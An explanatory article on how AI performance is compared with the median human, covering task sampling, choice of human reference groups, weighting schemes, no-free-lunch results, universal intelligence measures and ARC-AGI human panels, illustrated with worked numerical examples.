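# Comparing AI performance with the median human on sampled tasks

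## What does it mean to compare an AI with the median human?

Most claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) has reached "human level" are based on a test. Researchers choose some tasks, give them to an AI system and a group of people, and reduce the scores to a single figure that shows whether the AI did better or worse than the people. The people are often represented by their median score, which is the score of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from worst to best. Researchers have made such comparisons on video games, exam questions, paid freelance work, psychological tests and forecasts of world events.

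An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. An AI system is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and use the word "scaffold" for extra software that helps a system with certain tasks, such as a calculator app. A scaffold is also commonly called a harness, meaning whatever gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and means of acting. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, because its parts may not be separable and people will use them together anyway. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward because we wouldn't say a person becomes more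 intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models (AI models that learn from large amounts of text) and treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. Its example is GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning using grade-school word problems and is scored by counting the answers that exactly match the correct one. In this literature, a "task" can be one question, a whole video game or a freelance job lasting days, as long as the work can be scored.

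A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks as the AI. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends human baselines because without some reference like this, nobody can tell whether 10% on a test is a strong performance or a poor one. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

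### The choices behind a comparison

Anyone comparing an AI with the median human at school mathematics has to decide whether to include only word problems or also geometry and proofs. The task distribution is the full set of tasks the comparison is meant to cover, with a weight for each kind. A convenient source of questions can misrepresent it badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. People who set such exams choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on these questions would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

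Anyone comparing an AI with the median human must choose which people to sample, because twelve-year-olds, adults in general and mathematics teachers would give three different medians. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In practice, the choice of people is much less uniform. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares six benchmarks that use different human baselines: one uses generalist physicians without a search engine, and another uses experts taking a graduate science test. On two more, the human score is assumed to be 100% because the designers picked tasks that people routinely do. The paper rightly warns against comparing scores across the benchmarks.

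She also has to decide whether the people may use a calculator, how long they get, and whether they see worked examples first. Burnell and colleagues want the people and the AI to get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. If the conditions differ, readers at least need to know. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological topics, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and any important difference between the people's test and the AI's.

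Scoring is not always easy. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching at least in part, which gives an answer with a sound method and one slip the same zero as a blank page. Essays and designs have no single right answer, so they need human or artificial judges. The scores must then be combined, and the choice of how to do so matters because a mean, a median and other summaries of the same data can give different results.

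These choices explain much of why one headline can report that AI has passed humans while another reports that it lags behind. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the contradiction to the task distribution and the sample of people. They would keep humans as the reference but replace the single "average person", which hides the variation between people and between skills, with a scale for each capability. Each level on a scale would be tied to the share of the world's population that succeeds at that level.

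### The basic formula

Write $h_{ij}$ for the score of person $i$ on task $j$, and $a_j$ for the AI's score on the same task. The median person's score on task $j$ is

$$H_j = \operatorname{median}_i \, h_{ij}.$$

Divide the AI's score by it, task by task, and take the median of the results over the sampled tasks:

$$R = \operatorname{median}_j \left( \frac{a_j}{H_j} \right).$$

Suppose an AI scores 30, 40 and 90 on three tasks where the median person scores 60, 20 and 50. The ratios are 0.5, 2 and 1.8, so $R$, their median, is 1.8, which puts the AI 80% above the median person. The order of the steps matters, because dividing the AI's median score (40) by the median of the human scores (50) gives 0.8, which puts the AI 20% below.

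With an odd number of tasks, $R$ exceeds 1 exactly when the AI outscores the median person on more than half of them. It works as a vote among tasks, and the units of the scores don't affect the outcome. (With an even number, the usual convention averages the two middle ratios. Ratios of 0.9 and 1.3 then give 1.1, although the AI won only one task of two.)

The size of $R$ is less robust, because a ratio needs a meaningful zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%. If an AI scores 50% and the median person scores 40%, the ratio is 1.25. Measured from the guessing level, the scores are 25 and 15, and the ratio is 1.67. Researchers who work on games usually subtract the score of random play from both scores before dividing, and call the result a human-normalised score. The uncorrected ratio is also undefined on any task where the median person scores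 zero, and it needs scores for which higher is better.

### Three medians that people confuse

$R$ contains two medians, one over people and one over tasks. Before computing anything like $R$, many studies take a third median, over repeated runs of one AI or over several AIs.

The median person is defined separately for each task. Burnell and colleagues rate a system by the percentage of the human sample it outperforms, and the median person is at 50% on that scale. On another task, the median person may be someone else.

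The median across tasks is the middle value of one system's results. *Hadamard Representation* (2024), a paper on methods for training game-playing programs, describes the calculation for 51 Atari video games: average the program's repeated runs on each game, rescale that average using the random and human scores for the game, sort the results, and take the middle value. The literature calls this the "median human-normalised score", which is easy to misread. The median is taken over games, and the human score for each game is a single reference number that need not come from a median person. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), which reports this median for 41 Atari games, points out that a system could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing it.

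An AI can answer the same question differently each time, so its result may be reported as a median over several runs. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), one way of scoring a model is to ask it five times for the probability of an event and keep the median, which generally gave better forecasts than a single answer. Comparing that median with a person's single answer would give the AI five attempts and the person one. Repeated runs can also be used to imitate a crowd. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the same word task to each of 35 models 700 times, to get about as many responses as there were people in the human sample. However, 700 answers from one model measure how much that model varies, and it would be a mistake to treat them as a population of 700 individuals.

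Other studies take the median over several AI systems. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) put questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and used the median of their three probabilities as the group's forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) took the median of twelve models' forecasts, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) recounts, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this crowd and a crowd of human forecasters. This doesn't show that a typical model matches a typical person, or that any one of the twelve matches the human crowd. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that groups of models can approach a human crowd even when the individual models lag behind it.

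The same problem arises on the human side. If three people answer three yes-or-no questions and each gets a different one wrong, the median person scores two out of three, but the majority answer is right all three times. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found this effect in real data, where pooling several people's answers by majority vote consistently raised accuracy. "The median human forecast" is therefore often much harder to beat than "the median human forecaster", and a reader has to check which of them an AI has beaten.

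### Three people and one AI

A small invented example shows how far a median can carry a claim.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 150 |
| Person B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 150 |
| Person C | 50 | 10 | 90 | 150 |
| Median person | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

The AI's ratio is 60/50 on every task, so $R$ is 1.2. It beats the median person on all three tasks and its total is higher than any person's, but on each task someone beats it by 30 points.

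"Better than most people" is true for these people and these tasks, since the AI outscores two of the three people on each task and all three on the total. "Better than people at most tasks" is true if "people" means the median person, whom the AI outscores on all three tasks, or any one named person, whom it outscores on two. It is false if "people" means whoever is best at each task, because the AI doesn't outscore that person on any task. "Better than anyone" is true only of the total, and even there the AI loses to the three people as a team, who score 270 if each takes the task he or she is best at.

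The median person in the table is C on task 1, A on task 2 and B on task 3. This is a problem for a natural reading of the cognitive profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose. They write that a system above the sample median on all ten of their mental faculties has shown it can match the capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the half can consist of different people each time. In the table, the AI is above the median on every task but does not match any one person on all three.

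How strange the result can get depends on how people's strengths are spread across tasks. Suppose the three people are specialists, each scoring 90 on a different task and 10 on the other two. The median score is then 10 on every task, so an AI that scores 20 on each has an $R$ of 2, even though its total of 60 is below everyone's 110. Now suppose each person scores 10 on a different task and 90 on the other two. The median is then 90 on every task, so an AI that scores 80 on each loses to the median every time, even though its total of 240 is above everyone's 190. A reader can't tell from an $R$ above 1 alone which of these patterns the data follow. Most people have never learned most trades, so skilled work looks rather like the specialist case, which therefore deserves the most suspicion.

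Real data also show the gap between "most" and "anyone". *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning from each other as possible. Several leading models, from a set released between January 2023 and June 2025, beat the human average. GPT-4's average score, with its randomness setting turned up, was higher than 72% of human scores. But the better half of the people averaged higher than every model. Both results can be true because the average of the better half is well above the median, at around the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that everyone in the better half beat every model.

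### Why anyone samples tasks

Researchers can't test an AI on every mathematics problem or every task people do for a living, so they test a sample and generalize to the rest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions. That score matters mainly because people expect it to hold for other questions. Drawing the questions at random justifies this expectation. If every question in the population had the same chance of selection, only chance can make the sample unrepresentative, and statisticians can calculate how large the error is likely to be. For 430 out of 500, or 86%, the usual 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and it stays about the same whether the population holds ten thousand questions or ten million. The same reasoning applies to the share of tasks on which an AI beats the median person.

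*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two things such a score might mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because a different draw of questions would have given a different score, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions of the same sort. Concluding that a model "reasons well" requires a further inference, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter stresses, and a larger sample of such questions does not strengthen that inference.

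All of this assumes that someone drew the tasks at random from a defined population. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for at least part of their questions, and 7.0% used only random sampling.

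## From what population of tasks is the sample drawn?

Suppose someone wants to compare an AI with people at "office work". The task distribution is all the office work people do, but nobody has a list of it. Researchers therefore sample from an existing list, called the sampling frame, and discard tasks they can't run on a computer or score. If the frame omits half the work, or discarding tasks removes the hard half, even a perfectly random sample represents only the tasks that remain.

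### What drops out on the way

The usual sampling frame for paid work is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. A study may not be able to use every task. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which matches instructions people write for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) to occupations, started with the 18,797 task statements in O\*NET's 2025 edition. It needed an importance rating for each statement, which O\*NET gets from surveys, so it dropped the 846 statements without one. This removed under 5% of the statements but eliminated 26 occupations entirely.

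Limiting the sample to computer work excludes far more tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted 5,806 task descriptions in O\*NET that involve a computer. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, narrowed 831 occupations to 44 by picking those with high total wages and mostly digital tasks.

The remaining items are still kinds of task. Nobody can attempt O\*NET's "Prepare adjusting journal entries" until someone supplies a ledger, instructions and a way of marking the result. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out that the work being tested depends heavily on these details. Reviewing a grant from a prepared dossier is different work from finding the evidence in an archive, because someone else has already chosen the evidence in the dossier. They also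 warn that a benchmark named after an occupation may cover only a small fraction of it.

Scoring can narrow the task further by checking only part of the work. Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a submission could alter the source data and still pass. In one task, the AI must write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals. Passing is therefore poor evidence that an AI gets the data right, though it is good evidence that the AI can write a script that runs.

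### Why not weight every possible task equally?

One might hope to escape these choices by averaging over every possible task with equal weight. The no-free-lunch theorems rule that out. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version for classification, where a system sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, every system has the same expected error rate on the inputs it hasn't seen:

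$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. With two labels the error rate is one half, which is what a coin would achieve.

They illustrate the reasoning with the colour of the sky. Suppose the sky can be blue or green, and it has been blue for two days. Of the eight possible three-day sequences, only two fit: blue-blue-blue and blue-blue-green. Equal weights make these equally likely, so predicting blue and predicting green each succeed half the time. The same would be true after a thousand years of blue skies, because exactly two sequences would still fit. The theorem covers any rule for turning examples into guesses, including whatever rule a person follows, so the median person, the best AI and a coin toss all do equally well.

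According to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, the theorems show that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. He stresses that they don't recommend weighting all problems equally. A method that beats random search on some problems must lose by as much on the others, so nobody can justify preferring it without arguing for a particular distribution.

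In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for the tie in optimisation problems, where a program searches for an input with a good value. When all problems in a finite set are equally likely, the tie holds only if the set includes every reshuffling of each problem's values among its inputs. Problems of practical interest are unlikely to form such a set. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorems' practical relevance also depends on the distribution of real-world problems. Lattimore and Hutter note, however, that some non-uniform distributions also produce a tie. A claim that an AI outperforms people "at tasks in general" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies how the tasks are weighted.

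### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, keep every task a computer could simulate and give the simple ones more weight. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under test. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which receives the system's actions and returns observations and rewards, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long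 irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards a system, on average, for guessing as most people do.

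Specialists have low universal intelligence under this formula. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns a high reward in the chess environment, which has a small weight, and little anywhere else.

The measure faces serious objections. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest. The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits to $K$, but $K$ is in an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

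Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can change a system's score. They construct weights that favour an environment in which a system gets no further reward once it departs from one chosen policy. Such weights can bring the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, arbitrarily close to the minimum. They can also choose weights that bring the score of any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

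Even a population of tasks defined by an equation needs a sampling frame and a filter before anyone can test on it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random bits until they formed a complete program, then used the program as an environment. A program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the sampling already weights the environments and a plain average of the rewards is enough. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle and programs that had no instructions for reading input or writing output. They based their reference machine on BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and acknowledge that the choice matters, since a language built around lists would give more weight to tasks about lists. They would prefer a machine that resembled the real world, but it would be much harder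 to build.

Legg and Hutter's measure does not involve a median person. They wanted an absolute scale because IQ-style scores are relative to a group. To use their population of tasks for a human comparison, researchers would have to test people on random programs.

### Games, occupations, markets and abilities

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines its population as every game that people could devise for one another, the "Multiverse of Human Games", and weights each game by how likely people are to create and spread it. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games as miniatures of real activities, so that together the games exercise nearly every human skill. However, games that nobody can learn or enjoy don't spread, so the population is already selected to suit people, which favours them in a comparison with AI. The sampling frame is also narrower than this population.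 Ying and colleagues started with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam and kept 100 that were popular, quick to play and easy to convert. They acknowledge that these cover only casual digital games.

Occupational databases are better suited to questions about jobs, and their tasks can be weighted using government statistics on employment and pay. But the databases leave out unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children. Their categories also fit tasks loosely, because the same piece of work can occur in several jobs. For example, Hua and colleagues note that compiling a table of figures from reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. They propose that benchmarks also state which of 18 broader activities, such as analysis or record-keeping, a task represents.

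Tasks drawn from a market come with firmer evidence that somebody wanted the work done. *JobBench* (2026) describes the Remote Labor Index as using complete remote-work projects. But a market for remote projects contains only work that a client can explain to a stranger and check from a distance. Much of what an employee does is unlikely to appear there because it depends on knowing the firm.

Other researchers begin with a list of mental abilities, such as Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and look for items that demand them. Romero and colleagues use 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge, and have a language model rate each test item on every dimension from 0 to 5 or above, following written rubrics. Such ratings can reveal that no item in a test demands a particular ability, but they can't determine how much each ability should count. Nobody can measure how much "memory" or "planning"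 there is in the world, so any overall score across abilities depends on the weights its designers prefer.

### How selection tilts the comparison

Once researchers have a sampling frame, they can draw tasks from it at random or take whichever are easiest to get, which is called convenience sampling. Lattimore and Hutter give an example, about training data, of how badly convenience sampling can mislead. The 16 four-digit strings of 0s and 1s are listed in order, and the correct answer for each is its first digit. Anyone who sees only the first eight answers, which are all zero, concludes that the answer is always zero and gets the other eight wrong. Tossing a coin for each string to decide whether to reveal its answer would very likely expose the real rule. Researchers who test an AI only on the questions that are easiest to get run the same risk of generalizing from an unrepresentative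 sample.

Expert-written items are usually more relevant, but experts have to write items that others can attempt and mark. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations and concluded that designers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. Developers can also train AI most easily on such work, so this selection probably overstates AI's ability.

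Choosing tasks by who succeeds at them has a much stronger effect. Suppose an AI and a typical person both attempt 1,000 tasks. Both succeed on 600, only the AI succeeds on 200, only the person on 100, and neither on the other 100.

| Tasks kept | Number | AI's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 70% |
| Those the AI fails | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Those the person passes | 700 | 86% | 100% |
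| Those the person passes and the AI fails | 100 | 0% | 100% |

The AI is ahead on the full set and behind on every selection from it. Keeping only tasks that the person passes fixes the human score at 100%, so the AI can tie at best. There are good reasons to select tasks in these ways. A test that current AI already passes can't measure further progress, and tasks that people pass are known to be solvable. Bean and colleagues recommend including items that probe known weaknesses, such as one question in several phrasings, because language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. But the resulting score can't be used to estimate how the AI does on the whole population.

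Selecting for AI failures also exaggerates later progress. Suppose the designers test an AI once on each task and keep the tasks it fails. If it succeeds half the time on some tasks, about half of those tasks would enter the benchmark, and the same AI would pass about half of them on a second attempt. A new model that is no better overall but fails on different tasks would appear to be an even larger improvement.

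### How benchmarks sample in practice

Random sampling is rare, as the figures from Bean and colleagues in the previous section showed. In their review, 55.2% of benchmarks used targeted sampling at least in part, which means defining a space of tasks and deliberately choosing items within it. Criterion sampling, which means using a rule to select items from a larger set, appeared in 46.2%. The categories overlap because many benchmarks combine methods.

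The review gives two figures for convenience sampling that don't quite match. According to its results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily accessible data and "another 27.0%" did so in part, which would total 39.3%. Its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. Many benchmarks reused material, with 42.6% taking items from existing benchmarks and 38.2% from human exams and other pre-existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

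The review's figure of 32.4% for benchmarks with a human baseline comes from its codebook, which lists 146 benchmarks with a baseline and 305 without, a total slightly higher than the 445 articles reviewed. Bean and colleagues took their articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so they would have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Wang and colleagues' mapping includes some of those, and shows a heavy tilt towards programming. Computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment but dominates the tasks. Management, where they classify 88% of the work as digital, makes up 1.4% of the examples they mapped, and legal work, 70% digital, makes up 0.3%. They used language models to classify the tasks, and people who checked a sample of 90 agreed about nine times in ten, so classification errors wouldn't explain a gap this large.

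### What the weights do to the score

Imagine an AI that succeeds on 90% of text tasks and 10% of design tasks. If $w$ is the share of text in the population, its overall score is

$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w).$$

The same AI scores 74% (0.72 + 0.02) when text tasks make up 80% of the population, and 26% (0.18 + 0.08) when they make up 20%.

Both figures can come from the same office. Suppose that in a 40-hour week a worker completes 80 text tasks of 6 minutes each, paid at $90 an hour, and 20 design tasks of 96 minutes each, paid at $30 an hour. Text is then 80% of the tasks but only 8 of the 40 hours.

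| Weight by | Text | Design | AI's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Wages | 43% | 57% | 44% |
| Hours | 20% | 80% | 26% |

If "succeeds" means outscoring the median person and each task counts once, the AI succeeds on most tasks, and $R$, the median ratio from the previous section, is above 1. If tasks are weighted by hours or wages instead, the AI loses to the median person on most of the work.

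Weighting by number of tasks helps estimate how well the AI will do on the next request, weighting by hours how much of the working week it could take over, and weighting by wages how much of the payroll. Wang and colleagues weight each field of work in two ways, by its number of workers and by that number multiplied by the median salary. The second gives more weight to well-paid fields such as management. O\*NET's importance ratings average survey answers on a five-point scale, so a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the hours or twice the value of a 2. *JobBench* instead builds on surveys of which tasks workers would like to delegate.

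Researchers can reweight a lopsided sample if it contains enough of each kind of task. If a sample has 100 text tasks and five design tasks, giving design 80% of the weight makes the result depend mostly on those five tasks. If the sample has no design tasks, reweighting can't make up for their absence. Covering more occupations doesn't determine the weights, either. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations missing from *GDPval*, bringing the total to 80 occupations, but states that the added tasks are not a sample weighted by economic output.

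### Why testers keep tasks secret

A random sample represents the population only if being in the sample doesn't make a task easier for the AI. If the questions and answers leak into its training data, it may recall the answers. Suppose an AI can do 60% of the tasks in a population and has memorised the answers to half of the test. It gets all of that half right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 80%. A person who hasn't seen the questions gets no such boost. A larger test drawn from the same leaked source would have the same bias.

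Bean and colleagues give GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of this problem. Models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind written by other researchers, which they take as a likely sign that the original questions had leaked. A published test can lose its value even if nobody cheats, because developers keep whichever methods raise the score and, over many rounds, end up with methods that suit those particular questions.

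The usual remedy is to keep some tasks private. Ying and colleagues publish 10% of their games and keep the rest as a private test set, so developers can see what kind of task to expect but can't train on most of the games. However, outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes or judge for themselves whether they represent the population. Ying and colleagues partly address this by comparing the public games with the full set, and report that difficulty and model performance are distributed similarly in both.

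## Which people stand for human performance, and under what conditions?

The people who attempt the tasks form the human reference group. Published human scores on one family of visual puzzles range from under 50% to 100%, depending on who took part, how many tries they had, and whether each person had to solve the puzzles alone.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, so researchers can test almost anyone on them.

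### Kinds of reference group

Crowdworkers, who do short jobs online for small payments, are the easiest people to recruit. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave more than 900 of them puzzles from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. Most people received five puzzles, with three attempts at each. Participants solved 64.2% on average, but a third of them solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out before finishing. Counting the missing puzzles as failures lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them as successes raises it to 68.9%.

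Crowdworkers choose to sign up, so their average performance may differ from that of adults in general. A claim about adults in general needs a representative sample, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose. But a representative sample is a poor choice for skilled work such as contract drafting, because the scores would mainly reflect the fact that few adults have ever drafted a contract.

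Tests of skilled work use trained professionals, whose training has to match the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, illustrates this with an invented report in which microbiologists average 71.2% on questions in their specialism and 58.3% on questions outside it. Calling both scores "expert performance" would hide a gap of about 13 points.

Other researchers take the best result from a few strong performers, or pool a group's successes, counting a task as solved if anyone in the group solves it. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they solved 100% between them. Pooling adds only two points here because both people already scored close to 100%. It adds far more for the crowdworkers, about ten of whom attempted each puzzle. They averaged 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles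 they attempted were solved by at least one of them.

The choice of group has already changed a verdict on AI. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe this as the first time a model passed the nominal human baseline. Both scores were above the crowdworkers' average and below those of the two individual testers. (The comparison is rough, because the model, the crowdworkers and the two testers each faced a different subset of the puzzles.)

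### ARC-AGI-2's human panel

In 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles, released ARC-AGI-2, which it described as harder for AI with the "same relative ease for humans" (ARC Prize, 2025). eWeek reported that the human panel averaged 60%, based on tests of more than 400 people. Yet ARC Prize could also claim that people solve all of the puzzles, because at least two people had solved each one.

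Chollet and colleagues report that the panel's 407 participants worked at computers in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. They came from many professions, and neither their occupation nor their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles had a clear, statistically significant relationship with their scores. They received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The researchers deliberately tested more puzzles than they needed, and kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within their first two attempts. About two-thirds of the puzzles had a single test grid. Two more people then checked every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

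The same study gives several human scores, depending on what it counts.

| What is counted | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average reported at launch | 60% |
| Successful attempts at test grids, all candidate puzzles | 62% |
| Successful attempts at test grids, after selection | 66% |
| Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle, after selection | 75% |
| Puzzles solved by at least two people | 100% |

The 100% is a product of the selection rule, since the researchers removed any puzzle that would have lowered it. The rule is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. Suppose that ten people try a puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

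$$1 - 0.7^{10} - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{9} \approx 0.85,$$

so a puzzle that 70% of people fail would usually qualify. The claim that people can solve every puzzle is true of the panel and supports the conclusion that no puzzle is impossible. It doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

The lower figures probably understate what people could do. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a puzzle for six seconds and moved on was counted as failing it. Participants also had a financial reason to move on from hard puzzles. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, so a participant could use ten minutes to attempt about four other puzzles and earn about $13 at the panel's average success rate, instead of spending them on a hard puzzle for a chance at $5.

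An AI that solved 80% of the puzzles would be well ahead of the average participant and well behind the pool. The choice of baseline matters for any system that scores between 60% and 100%, but it made no difference in May 2025, when no model that Chollet and colleagues listed scored above 3.0%. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize has since changed the baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark made of games, from the second-best player to the median player on each level.

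### Few people are above the median at everything

A median sounds like a modest standard, and on one task it is, because half of the people exceed it. Exceeding it on many tasks at once is rare. If ten abilities are independent of each other, a person has a one-half chance of being above the median on each, so the share of people who are above it on all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

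Human abilities are not independent, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose instead that each ability is normally distributed and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce this is to give each person a general component $G$ and ten specific components $E_1, \dots, E_{10}$, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, and to define ability $j$ as

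$$X_j = G + E_j.$$

Half of the variation in each ability then comes from the shared component, which makes the correlation 0.5. The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median on ability $j$ when $E_j$ is greater than $-G$, and above it on all ten when $-G is smaller than every $E_j$. $-G$ and the ten specific components are eleven independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest. The probability of being above the median on all ten is therefore 1 in 11. For twenty abilities, it would be 1 in 21.

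This matters for the cognitive profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose, in which a system can score above the human median on all ten mental faculties. Perhaps one person in eleven has such a profile, so calling the system a "median human" understates its performance. But it can also be overrated, because a system only just above each median beats someone on all ten faculties only if that person is below the median on all of them. By symmetry, such people are also perhaps 1 in 11, or 1 in 1,024 if the faculties are independent. To beat half of people on all ten independent faculties, a system would have to be at about the 93rd percentile on each, because $0.933^{10}$ is about 0.5.

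Burnell and colleagues also say that a system at the 99th percentile on each of the ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample on all of them. This claim is more defensible. If the faculties are independent, about 90% of people ($0.99^{10}$) score below the system on all ten, and the other 10% beat it on at least one. If the faculties are positively correlated, between 90% and 99% of people score below it on all ten.

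### A different specialist for each task

At the other extreme, some comparisons measure the AI against whoever is best at each task. An AI might be compared with an accountant on the accounts, a translator on the translation and an engineer on the design, a standard that no single person could meet either.

Even a small panel makes a demanding opponent if researchers keep only the best result. Suppose that $k$ experts from one pool attempt a task and nobody ties. Another expert from the same pool beats the best of them only if he or she would have come first among all $k+1$, which has a probability of

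$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

A typical expert has a one in three chance of beating the best of two other experts on a task, and a one in four chance of beating the best of three. Over eight unrelated tasks, that expert would have less than a 3% chance of beating the best of three on more than half of them. An AI that loses to the best of several experts may therefore still be better than most experts.

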